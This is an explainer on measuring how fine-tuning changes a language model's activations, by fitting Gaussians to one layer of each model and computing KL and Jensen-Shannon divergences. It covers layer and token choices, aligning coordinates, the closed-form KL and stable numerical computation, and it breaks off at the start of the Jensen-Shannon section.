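# Comparing the activation distributions of two models with Gaussian KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the role of Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage

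## Activations of two models, and their summary by mean and covariance

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as input. Fine-tuning a language model (continuing its training on a smaller, more specialised body of text) changes these activations as well as the model's answers. To measure how much the activations have changed, researchers can run the old and new models on text, collect the activations from one layer of each, fit a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve extended to many dimensions) to each collection, and compute a divergence between the two Gaussians. The usual choices are the Kullback-Leibler (KL) and Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergences, which both measure how far apart two probability distributions are. Fitting a Gaussian requires an estimate of the covariance, the table of how the activations vary together. There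 are often too few samples to estimate such a large table reliably, so many people add a correction called shrinkage, often with the widely used Ledoit-Wolf estimator.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) divides measures for comparing networks into functional ones, which use only the outputs, and representational ones, which use the activations of intermediate layers. A Gaussian divergence is representational. The two kinds of measure can disagree, because two models can produce the same outputs from quite different activations. A large divergence therefore doesn't prove that behaviour has changed. If the outputs do differ, the activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference.

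### From text to a cloud of vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position has a vector, called the *residual stream*, that each layer adds to in turn. An *activation* is the vector that one layer produces for one position. Its number of entries is the *hidden dimension*, written $d$, which is 768 in GPT-2 small and 4096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

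Each activation is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. If we run a model on many texts and keep $n$ activations from one layer, we get a cloud of $n$ points, or equivalently a table with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Doing the same with a second model gives a second cloud.

Most of the measures in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues compare two such tables with their rows matched, so row 17 of each table comes from the same input. A Gaussian divergence ignores this matching because it depends only on each table's mean and covariance, which stay the same when the rows are shuffled. It compares the two distributions by where they lie in the space, which directions they spread along, and how far. If fine-tuning only exchanged the vectors of two equally common words, the two distributions would be identical and the divergence would be zero, although a row-by-row comparison would show a large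 change at every occurrence of either word.

### Mean, covariance and the two divergences

The *sample mean* is the centre of the cloud, the average of each entry over all $n$ activations:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i .$$

The *sample covariance matrix* $S$ describes how the cloud spreads around that centre:

$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})^\top .$$

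The sample covariance is a $d$ by $d$ matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry of the activation vector. An off-diagonal value is positive when the two corresponding entries tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Some software divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$, which matters only for small $n$. The sample mean and covariance are estimates of the true mean $\mu$ and true covariance $\Sigma$, the values that unlimited text from the same source would give.

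Every covariance matrix has $d$ perpendicular principal directions, with zero covariance between the cloud's variation along any two of them. The variance along each direction is an *eigenvalue*, and the full list of eigenvalues is the *spectrum*. For example, if two entries each have variance 2 and the covariance between them is 1, the eigenvalues are 3, along the diagonal on which both entries rise together, and 1, along the diagonal on which one rises as the other falls. The two eigenvalues and the two original variances both sum to the total variance, 4. In language models the spectrum is very uneven. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, computed the covariance of GPT-2 small's residual stream over roughly 10,000 text sequences and found that the eigenvalues fall off approximately as a power of their rank, so a few directions have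 large variance and many have very little.

A Gaussian in $d$ dimensions is the distribution with density

$$\mathcal{N}(x;\mu,\Sigma) = (2\pi)^{-d/2}\,|\Sigma|^{-1/2}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\right),$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant, the product of the eigenvalues. The density peaks at the mean and falls off in nested ellipsoids whose axes point along the principal directions, each with a length proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue. Mean and covariance fix it completely. The formula contains $\Sigma^{-1}$, so every eigenvalue has to be above zero.

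For any two densities $p$ and $q$, Gaussian or otherwise, the two divergences are

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx ,$$

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q).$$

KL is the average of $\ln(p(x)/q(x))$ over points $x$ drawn from $p$. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, it has no upper limit, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. JS is the average of the KL divergences from $p$ and from $q$ to their equal mixture $m$, so it is symmetric and at most $\ln 2$, about 0.693. With natural logarithms, both are measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

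### Choosing the layer, the positions and the texts

Before anyone computes a mean there are decisions to make, and each of them changes what the final number measures.

The choice of layer can change the result, partly because the scale of activations changes with depth. In GPT-2 small, Conjecture found larger variances in later layers, so a shift of fixed length that is large relative to the spread in an early layer can be small relative to the spread in a late one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used the middle layer, where they expected the richest representations. Both models' activations also need to come from the same point within the layer, because the residual stream just after the attention step is a different vector from the residual stream at the end of the layer.

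Keeping the activations at every token position gives the most data, so 1,000 texts of 500 tokens each yield 500,000 activations. But the effective sample size is far smaller, because tokens from the same text share its topic and much of their context. *LongReD* (2025) used every position to compare a language model with a version of it adapted to longer texts. It compared the activations in matched pairs, however, averaging the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors at the same position.

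Averaging over each text leaves one vector per text, and it discards part of the covariance. For texts of equal length, and dividing by the number of vectors throughout, the covariance over all tokens splits exactly in two:

$$S_{\text{all tokens}} = S_{\text{between texts}} + S_{\text{within texts}} .$$

The first term is the covariance of the text averages, and the second is how tokens vary around the average of their own text. A comparison of text averages includes only the first term. If fine-tuning made tokens within a text more alike without changing any text's average, the change would appear only in the all-token comparison. When texts differ in length, the mean also differs between the two methods, because counting all tokens gives longer texts more weight. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) used one pooled vector per prompt and compared only the means, measuring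 the distance from the base model's mean to each tuned model's mean separately for each benchmark.

The last token is a popular choice because, in a model that reads from left to right, only the last position can draw on the entire text, and its activation is used to predict what comes next. The cloud therefore describes the model's state just before it continues each text. It also depends heavily on how the texts end. If every prompt ends with the same formatting marker, the cloud consists of $n$ activations of that marker in different contexts, and a divergence computed from it provides little information about how the models differ on ordinary words.

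Activations at the first few token positions are informative about narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference between the two models' activations separately at each of the first five positions. These averages were enough to reveal what many of the models had been trained on, while later positions were generally less informative. Pooling positions can dilute such an effect. For example, if fine-tuning shifts the activations by a vector $\delta$ at only the first five positions of 500-token texts, the mean over all tokens moves by $\delta/100$. However, the same method detected little or nothing after broad, chat-style fine-tuning.

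If both models read the same texts, any difference between their activations comes from the models. Different texts add a second source of difference, and the divergence doesn't show how much comes from each. It is easy to use different texts by accident, for example by collecting each model's activations on text that it wrote itself. How differently the models operate in use may be what someone wants to measure, but it is not the same as how differently they process a given text.

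Shared texts also reduce noise, even though the divergence never uses the matching. Call the two models A and B. With $n$ independently drawn texts and one activation from each, the sampling error in the difference between the two means has covariance

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\Sigma_A + \Sigma_B - C - C^\top\right),$$

where $C$ is the covariance between model A's activation and model B's activation for the same text. If the models are nearly identical, $C$ is nearly as large as $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ and most of the error cancels. With separate texts $C$ is zero and nothing cancels. In the extreme case of a model compared with itself, shared texts give a divergence of exactly zero while separate samples from the same source give a positive one, which can be large when samples are few relative to $d$. The choice of source matters as well. A model fine-tuned on medical questions may process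 medical text very differently from its base and news text hardly differently at all, so each measured divergence belongs to a pair of models and a body of text together.

What remains is arithmetic, with one trap in it. The covariance has to be centred, meaning that each cloud's own mean comes off before the products. Without that step the result is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top = \frac{n-1}{n}S + \bar{x}\bar{x}^\top ,$$

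and the extra term can swamp the rest. If the variances are around 1 and the mean vector has length 30, it adds 900 along the direction of the mean. Language models do have means of this lopsided kind. Conjecture found that GPT-2 small has a few coordinates with extreme values that stay much the same from token to token, and a value that hardly varies belongs in the mean. Subtracting the base model's mean from both clouds is a subtler version of the same error: the shift in the mean then reappears in the fine-tuned model's covariance, as if its spread had grown.

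### Why both models must share coordinates

KL and JS compare $p(x)$ with $q(x)$ at the same point $x$, so the comparison makes sense only if each coordinate, such as the 300th, plays the same role in both models' activations. For example, two Gaussians in two dimensions can both be centred at zero, the first with variance 9 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical, and the second with variances 1 and 9. The second is the first rotated by 90 degrees. The KL divergence between them is 3.56 nats, even if the two models store the same information and differ only in which axes they use.

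Klabunde and colleagues list the changes under which researchers commonly treat two sets of activations as equivalent: reordering the coordinates, rotating or reflecting them, rescaling everything by one factor, adding a constant vector, and more general linear and affine maps. A measure is invariant to one of these types of change only if its value stays the same when each model undergoes a *different* change of that type. Gaussian KL is not invariant to any of them. Applying the same invertible affine map to both sets of activations leaves it unchanged, but applying a map to only one set generally changes it.

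For a base model and its fine-tuned descendant this is usually harmless. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, and Minder and colleagues cite earlier work in which tuned models stayed very close to them, so the two models' coordinates still correspond. *Delta Activations* (2025) relies on this correspondence too, describing each fine-tuned model by the shift of its activations from a common base. Models tuned on similar material then form clusters, which would be hard to explain if every fine-tuning run rearranged the coordinates arbitrarily.

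Two models trained separately from random starting weights have no reason to order their hidden units the same way. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, start from the observation that a network's hidden units can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing the function it computes. The activations may also differ by a rotation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) notes that, with Gaussian starting weights, training with rotated activations gives the same distribution of training trajectories as training with unrotated ones. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) aligns two independently trained transformers with one rotation or reflection of the whole residual stream, plus reorderings inside the layers.

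In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) examined nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small public language model, that differed in their random seed. The rotation that best aligned one copy's activations with another's was statistically indistinguishable from a uniformly random one. McCann also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs activations from a dictionary of learned features, on one copy and applied it to another. The autoencoder reconstructed the second copy's activations less accurately than a constant guess of their average, but rotating the activations first restored nearly all of its accuracy. A mean and covariance fitted to one copy's activations depend on the axes like the autoencoder does, so a Gaussian KL between two unaligned copies would largely measure the random rotation.

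This is a single-author preprint on small models, and there is evidence that models don't differ only by an arbitrary rotation. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) found that rotations and reflections accounted well for the differences between independently trained convolutional image networks, but less well for those between copies of the deeper ResNet18. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that the coordinates of language models aren't completely arbitrary. They paired each coordinate of one model with its best-correlated coordinate in another and tested the pairs on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. It was higher with the models' own axes in all 12 pairs of models, so the difference is probably real, but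 it is far too small to justify comparing coordinates directly. Even two copies of one architecture that differed only in their seed had an average correlation of just 0.30.

Two checkpoints of one training run are an intermediate case. They come from the same starting weights, which suggests that they share coordinates, but McCann reports that the rotation account also holds across checkpoints within a run. If the checkpoints are far apart in training, it is therefore worth checking whether they share coordinates before interpreting a divergence between them as a change in content.

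The orthogonal Procrustes fit can both check whether the two models share coordinates and align them if they don't. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred activations of the two models on the same texts, in the same row order. The fit finds the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings $XR$ closest to $Y$ in squared error. The solution is $R = UV^\top$, where $UDV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$. If $R$ is close to the identity, the models share coordinates. A random rotation lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{2d}$ from the identity, which is 90.5 for $d = 4096$. A moderate distance is ambiguous, because $R$ is poorly determined along directions with almost no variance, and this can inflate the distance.

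After alignment, the divergence measures how the two activation distributions differ apart from their orientation, so it no longer reflects a real rotation caused by training or an accidental one. A more flexible alignment removes more of the difference between the models. An unrestricted affine map can map any Gaussian with an invertible covariance exactly onto any other, so minimising the divergence over such maps would give zero for every pair of models. The two models also need the same hidden dimension, because KL divergence is undefined between densities on spaces of different dimension.

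### Why a Gaussian, and how many numbers it takes

Mean and covariance don't determine a distribution by themselves; infinitely many share any given pair. There are two standard arguments for picking the Gaussian, and both follow from one identity, which appears as a lemma in *Moment Matching Denoising Gibbs Sampling* (2023). Let $p$ be the true distribution of the activations, $g$ the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as $p$, and $q$ any other Gaussian. Then

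$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,q) + H(g) - H(p),$$

where $H(p) = -\int p(x)\ln p(x)\,dx$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out and unpredictable a distribution is. The reason is short. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function of $x$, so the average of $\ln q(x)$ depends only on the mean and covariance of whatever distribution $x$ comes from. Since $p$ and $g$ agree on those, they give the same average, and only their entropies differ.

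When $q = g$, the first term on the right vanishes, leaving $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g) = H(g) - H(p)$. A KL divergence is never negative, so $H(g) \geq H(p)$, which means that the Gaussian has the largest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. Choosing any other distribution would assume some structure beyond the mean and covariance.

As $q$ varies, the difference $H(g) - H(p)$ stays fixed, and $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,q)$ reaches its minimum of zero when $q = g$. So the Gaussian with matching mean and covariance is closer to the data distribution, as measured by $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, than any other Gaussian. *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) proves the same result for a finite mean and a covariance with no zero eigenvalue. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ instead generally gives a different Gaussian, which may cover only one clump when the data form two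 well-separated clumps.

Neither argument shows that activations are Gaussian. The closest Gaussian $g$ can still be far from the activation distribution $p$, with a divergence of $H(g) - H(p)$ nats. Real activations do deviate from a Gaussian. In GPT-2, for example, some coordinates take extreme values.

The summary is more compact than a full description of the distribution, but still large. The mean has $d$ entries. The covariance matrix has $d^2$, of which $d(d+1)/2$ are distinct because the matrix is symmetric. For $d = 4096$, that is 4,096 mean entries and 8,390,656 distinct covariance entries, or 8,394,752 numbers for each model. Doubling the hidden dimension roughly quadruples the count. Keeping one activation from each of 10,000 texts gives 40,960,000 numbers, fewer than five for each Gaussian parameter.

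## KL divergence between two Gaussians

For two Gaussians, the integral that defines KL divergence has an exact solution in terms of their means and covariances. Let model A have mean $\mu_A$ and covariance $\Sigma_A$, and model B have $\mu_B$ and $\Sigma_B$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, start from this closed form:

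$$\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A-\mu_B)^\top\Sigma_B^{-1}(\mu_A-\mu_B) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B^{-1}\Sigma_A) - d + \ln\frac{|\Sigma_B|}{|\Sigma_A|}\right].$$

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The examples below assume that the means and covariances are known exactly. With few samples, the inverse covariance is hard to estimate, and errors in it can dominate the result.

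### Where the formula comes from

KL is the average of $\ln(p_A(x)/p_B(x))$ over activations $x$ drawn from A. Putting in the two Gaussian densities, the factors of $2\pi$ cancel and leave

$$\ln\frac{p_A(x)}{p_B(x)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{|\Sigma_B|}{|\Sigma_A|} - \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu_A)^\top\Sigma_A^{-1}(x-\mu_A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu_B)^\top\Sigma_B^{-1}(x-\mu_B).$$

If $x$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then for any fixed point $c$ and matrix $M$, the average of $(x-c)^\top M(x-c)$ is $\mathrm{tr}(M\Sigma) + (\mu-c)^\top M(\mu-c)$. We apply this rule to the two quadratic expressions with $x$ drawn from $A$, so $\mu=\mu_A$ and $\Sigma=\Sigma_A$. With $c=\mu_A$ and $M=\Sigma_A^{-1}$, the average is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_A^{-1}\Sigma_A) = \mathrm{tr}(I) = d$. With $c=\mu_B$ and $M=\Sigma_B^{-1}$, it is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B^{-1}\Sigma_A) + (\mu_A-\mu_B)^\top\Sigma_B^{-1}(\mu_A-\mu_B)$.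 Substituting these averages into the KL divergence gives the closed form.

The mean term is the squared distance between the two means, measured in units of B's spread. A shift of one standard deviation of B along one of B's principal directions adds half a nat, whatever its length in raw units. The trace is large when A varies a lot in directions where B varies little. The log-determinant compares the volumes of the two distributions. Without it, the divergence would be negative if A were a smaller copy of B with the same mean, because the trace would be less than $d$.

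The $-d$ and the $\ln|\Sigma_A|$ both come from the entropy of A, because KL is the average of $-\ln p_B(x)$ over A minus that entropy. Soch (2020) shows in *Proof* that a Gaussian has entropy $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln(2\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|\Sigma| + \tfrac{d}{2}$ nats.

### The covariance part, one direction at a time

The trace and the log-determinant are easier to read together. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ be the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_B^{-1}\Sigma_A$. Their sum is the trace, and their product is $|\Sigma_A|/|\Sigma_B|$, so

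$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B^{-1}\Sigma_A) - d + \ln\frac{|\Sigma_B|}{|\Sigma_A|}\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\lambda_i - 1 - \ln\lambda_i\right).$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the ratio of A's variance to B's along one of $d$ directions. When the two covariances share their principal directions, the $d$ directions are those principal directions, and each $\lambda_i$ is a ratio of eigenvalues. Otherwise the directions are generally not perpendicular, but they still split the covariance difference into $d$ contributions. Each contribution is nonnegative, and is zero only when $\lambda_i = 1$. For zero-mean Gaussians, the sum of these contributions is the whole divergence. Twice this sum is Stein's loss, a measure of error in covariance estimates; the R documentation page *kl_mvn function* notes the factor of two.

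| A's variance divided by B's ($\lambda$) | Contribution to KL(A‖B), in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 47.2 |

The contribution grows in proportion to $\lambda$ when A is much wider than B, but only logarithmically in $1/\lambda$ when A is much narrower. Near $\lambda = 1$ it is about $\tfrac{1}{4}(\lambda-1)^2$, so a small difference in variance adds little in any one direction, but the total over many directions can be large. If each of 4,096 directions has 10% more variance in A than in B, the divergence is 9.6 nats.

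Some applications keep only the diagonal of each covariance matrix, which turns the formula into a sum over coordinates and avoids inverting a large matrix. Aida and Bollegala (2023) do this in *Swap and Predict* because they consider it numerically more stable and more accurate for their data. However, the diagonal version cannot detect a change in correlations. For example, suppose two entries have the same means and variance 2 in both models, but their covariance is 1 in model A and $-1$ in model B. The diagonal version gives zero, while the full formula gives 0.67 nats because $\lambda$ is 3 along one diagonal of the plane and 1/3 along the other.

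### A small shift in a quiet direction

Suppose the activations have two coordinates, and the covariances are

$$\Sigma_A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.01\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_B = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.04\end{pmatrix}.$$

The means differ by 0.2 in coordinate 2 and agree in coordinate 1. Coordinate 1 contributes nothing to KL(A‖B). In coordinate 2, the variance ratio of $0.01/0.04 = 0.25$ contributes 0.32 nats and the mean shift contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.2^2/0.04 = 0.5$ nats, for a total of 0.82 nats.

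For KL(B‖A), the variance ratio is 4, which contributes 0.81 nats. The formula now divides the squared shift by A's smaller variance, so the shift contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.2^2/0.01 = 2$ nats. The total is 2.81 nats.

The same 0.2 shift in coordinate 1 would have added only $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.2^2/1 = 0.02$ nats to the KL in either order. In coordinate 2, it adds 25 times as much when measured against B's variance and 100 times as much against A's. So directions in which the activations hardly vary can dominate Gaussian KL. Language models have many such directions because their activation spectrum falls off steeply.

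Whether the low-variance directions should dominate depends on what the divergence is for. They should if it is meant to measure how well an observer could tell the two models apart from their activations, because a small shift present on nearly every input is easy to detect when the variance is low. A single activation from A gives an average of 0.82 nats of evidence for A over B. Ten independent activations give an average of 8.2 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 3,600 to 1 for an observer who began undecided.

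The effect on behaviour depends on how later layers use the activation. If a unit in the next layer adds the two coordinates with equal weight, its input shifts by 0.2 whichever coordinate moved. The standard deviation of that input is about 1, so the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of it is only 0.02 nats, and a shift in the quiet coordinate has little effect on this unit. But if a unit takes input only from coordinate 2, that input shifts by two of A's standard deviations. The effect on the output could then be large if the unit's weight on that coordinate is large.

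The mean and covariance don't show whether the network relies on a low-variance direction. A network can keep a coordinate nearly constant and still rely on its value, much as it relies on a bias. One could test this by adding the measured shift to the base model's activations in only the low-variance directions and measuring how much the output probabilities change.

### Which way round

Swapping A and B changed the KL divergence from 0.82 to 2.81 nats because KL averages over the first distribution. KL(tuned‖base) averages over the fine-tuned model's activations and measures how unusual they are under the base model's distribution. It rises steeply when fine-tuning creates variation in directions where the base model had almost none. KL(base‖tuned) averages over the base model's activations and rises steeply when fine-tuning removes most of the variation the base model had in some direction.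 If fine-tuning cuts the variance along one direction to a hundredth, KL(tuned‖base) rises by 1.81 nats and KL(base‖tuned) by 47.2.

KL(tuned‖base) is more practical for comparing several fine-tuned models with one base model because the formula inverts the base covariance, so every mean shift is measured on the same scale. KL(base‖tuned) inverts each tuned model's own covariance, so an identical shift contributes more to the divergence for a model with a smaller spread.

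Statistical usage often reverses this order. R Documentation's *Kullback-Leibler divergence between two multivariate normal distributions* describes the common reading, in which KL measures the information lost when one distribution is used to approximate the true one. The true distribution then goes first. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) also puts its fixed reference first. It fits a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance to the image features of each class, and uses KL to penalise departures from a reference Gaussian derived from the class's text description and the model's initial predictions. In this order, the penalty has the same effect as adding imaginary samples from the reference to the real ones. The fitted mean is a weighted average of the reference mean and the mean of the real samples, and it stays close to the reference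 mean when a class has few images.

Both orders of the two Gaussians are in use, so a reported KL value is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the order. Aida and Bollegala compute both orders when they compare the vectors that a single language model produces for a word in two bodies of text, to find words whose meaning has changed. They note that in earlier work the best-performing measure differed between languages.

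Zhang and colleagues derive the exact maximum of KL in one order given its value in the other, and this maximum doesn't depend on the dimension. If KL is 0.01 nats in one order, their formula gives a maximum of about 0.0115 nats in the other, so the order hardly matters when two Gaussians are very close. If KL is 2 nats in one order, the maximum in the other is about 71 nats.

These extremes require equal means and a covariance difference that lies entirely in one direction. The two orders agree much better when the difference is spread across many directions. Suppose KL(A‖B) is 10 nats because A has slightly less variance than B in each of 4,096 directions, by the same proportion. Then KL(B‖A) is 10.7 nats. If all 10 nats came from a single direction in which A had almost no variance, KL(B‖A) would be around 660 million. A very large gap between the two orders is therefore a warning that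 one of the models has almost no variance in at least one direction, because of either training or a faulty covariance estimate.

Adding the two orders gives a symmetric measure, the Jeffreys divergence. The log-determinants cancel in the sum. Nielsen (2025), in *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence*, gives the result for Gaussians, which in the present notation is

$$J(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_A\Sigma_B^{-1} + \Sigma_B\Sigma_A^{-1}) - 2d + (\mu_A-\mu_B)^\top(\Sigma_A^{-1}+\Sigma_B^{-1})(\mu_A-\mu_B)\right].$$

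In the two-coordinate example, the symmetric KL, KL(A‖B) + KL(B‖A), is 3.63 nats, and KL(B‖A) contributes more than three quarters of it. The larger term makes up most of the sum. Like KL, the sum has no upper limit, which is one reason to want a bounded symmetric measure such as JS. Some people halve the sum, so two published values of "symmetric KL" for the same pair of distributions can differ by a factor of two.

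Symmetry doesn't make either quantity a distance. If three checkpoints have the same covariance and their means are spaced one standard deviation apart along a line, the divergence between neighbours is 0.5 nats, but the divergence between the first and last is 2 nats, because the mean term grows with the square of the shift. Zhang and colleagues show that if two small steps have divergences $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the divergence from start to finish is at most about $3\varepsilon_1 + 3\varepsilon_2 + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2}$. Over a run of many checkpoints, the divergence between the first and last can still be large even when the divergences between neighbours are small, so it is safer to measure it directly.

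### Changing coordinates and dropping dimensions

Suppose we apply one invertible linear map $M$ to the activations of both models. The difference between the means becomes $M(\mu_A-\mu_B)$, and each covariance $\Sigma$ becomes $M\Sigma M^\top$. In the mean term, the new inverse covariance is $M^{-\top}\Sigma_B^{-1}M^{-1}$, and its outer factors cancel against the two copies of $M$. For the covariance part,

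$$(M\Sigma_B M^\top)^{-1}(M\Sigma_A M^\top) = M^{-\top}\left(\Sigma_B^{-1}\Sigma_A\right)M^\top .$$

This matrix has the same eigenvalues as $\Sigma_B^{-1}\Sigma_A$, so every $\lambda_i$ stays the same and so does the divergence.

The units of the coordinates therefore do not affect the divergence. Multiplying coordinate 300 by a thousand in both models does not change it, and neither does dividing every coordinate in both models by the base model's standard deviation for that coordinate. Dividing each model's activations by that model's own standard deviations does change the divergence, because it removes part of the difference that the divergence should measure.

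Invariance also explains why low-variance directions contribute so much to the divergence. A linear map could stretch the low-variance coordinate of the example until it had the largest variance, and the divergence would still be 0.82 nats. Any invariant measure has to depend on the size of a shift relative to the spread, because the absolute size changes with the choice of units.

The KL divergence between the true distributions stays the same when both are transformed by the same smooth map with a smooth inverse, even if the map is nonlinear. Gaussian KL can change under such a nonlinear map when the activations aren't Gaussian, because the means and covariances after the map depend on more than the means and covariances before it.

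Dropping dimensions is different, because a projection can't be undone. If $P$ is a matrix with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, where $k$ is less than $d$, the projected activations $Px$ have mean $P\mu$ and covariance $P\Sigma P^\top$. Their KL divergence is never larger than the original. To see why, split the activation, after a suitable change of coordinates, into a part $y$ that the projection keeps and a part $z$ that it discards. Then

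$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_A(y,z)\,\|\,p_B(y,z)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_A(y)\,\|\,p_B(y)\big) + \text{average over } p_A(y) \text{ of } \mathrm{KL}\big(p_A(z\,|\,y)\,\|\,p_B(z\,|\,y)\big).$$

The last term is an average of KL divergences, so it can't be negative. Nielsen notes that KL belongs to a family called the f-divergences, none of which can increase when the data is made coarser. The true JS divergence also belongs to this family.

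A divergence in fewer dimensions is therefore a lower bound on the full one, and it takes less compute. How tight the bound is depends on which dimensions are kept. People often keep the directions of largest variance, as in principal component analysis. In the two-coordinate example, that would keep coordinate 1 and give a divergence of zero, while keeping coordinate 2 would preserve all 0.82 nats. A small value after such a projection shows that the two models' activations have similar distributions in the high-variance directions, but they may still differ in the others.

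### Computing it without losing the answer

Evaluating the closed form directly in code can fail even when both covariance matrices are well-conditioned, usually because of the determinant. If each of 4,096 eigenvalues is 0.01, the determinant is $10^{-8192}$, but the smallest positive number that double precision can represent is about $5\times10^{-324}$. The computer rounds the determinant to zero, and its logarithm becomes minus infinity.

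The standard remedy is to factor each covariance as $\Sigma = LL^\top$, where $L$ is a lower-triangular matrix called the Cholesky factor. Every term of the formula then comes from these factors:

1. For the log-determinant, add up logarithms of the diagonal entries: $\ln|\Sigma| = 2\sum_i \ln L_{ii}$. No product of thousands of small numbers ever appears.
2. For the mean term, solve $L_B\,y = \mu_A-\mu_B$ for $y$ and take the sum of the squares of its entries.
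3. For the trace, solve $L_B\,Y = L_A$ for the matrix $Y$ and take the sum of the squares of all its entries.

Solving a triangular system is faster than forming $\Sigma_B^{-1}$ and usually more accurate. The blog post *KL divergence between two full-rank Gaussians in PyTorch* (2024) gives code that uses such a solve, with PyTorch's KL function as the reference. When a user supplies an inverse covariance, the code in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributions.multivariate_normal* also uses a factorisation and a triangular solve to obtain the Cholesky factor of the covariance. For $d = 4096$, each matrix takes up 134 megabytes in double precision, which an ordinary computer handles easily.

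Double precision is worth the extra memory because the variances span such a wide range. Single precision keeps about seven significant digits. If the largest variance is 10,000 and the smallest is 0.0001, rounding an entry of the covariance matrix can introduce an error of about 0.0006, which is larger than the smallest variance. The factorisation may then stop with an error, or finish and return a wrong value for the low-variance directions, which affect KL most.

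Converting to double precision at the end doesn't help if the program has already summed the covariance in single precision. The format of the stored activations also matters. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds values between 512 and 1,024 to the nearest multiple of 4. In a coordinate that stays close to 1,000 on every input, this rounding can erase real variation or turn a small difference into a jump of 4.

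Two checks catch many mistakes. The divergence of a fitted Gaussian from itself should be zero up to rounding, and a clearly negative result always means a numerical error. It also helps to compute the individual $\lambda_i$ before interpreting the total, because a few directions may supply most of it. Standard routines for generalised eigenvalues return the $\lambda_i$ directly from the two covariances.

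### Dividing by the hidden dimension

Dividing KL by $d$ gives the average number of nats per dimension. This makes models of different widths comparable only when the difference is spread evenly over all directions. For example, a 10% increase in every variance gives 1.8 nats at $d = 768$ and 9.6 nats at $d = 4096$, but 0.0023 nats per dimension in both.

Dividing by $d$ is misleading when the difference is concentrated in a few directions. A shift of one standard deviation along a single direction adds 0.5 nats to the KL divergence at any width. Per dimension, this is more than five times smaller in the wider model, although the change is the same and just as easy to detect. It is safer to report the total divergence, the hidden dimension and the share of the total that comes from the few largest contributions.

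The dimension $d$ is usually the same at every layer of a model, so dividing KL by $d$ doesn't change which layer has the largest divergence. It also doesn't correct for differences between layers, such as the number of directions with almost no variance. A change of scale between layers doesn't affect KL if it is the same for both distributions, so it needs no correction. Dividing by $d$ doesn't remove sampling error either. That error depends on how $d$ compares with the number of samples, so two models of different widths measured on the same texts can have very different sampling error per dimension.

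## Jensen-Shannon divergence between two Gaussians

JS divergence is symmetric and bounded, but it has no known closed-form formula for two Gaussians, so papers that report a value may have computed any of several different quantities. These quantities are nearly equal when the two models are close, but can differ by a factor of ten or more when the models are far apart.

### Why the exact value has no known formula

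Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the two fitted Gaussian densities and $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_A+p_B)$ their equal mixture. JS can be written as a difference of entropies:

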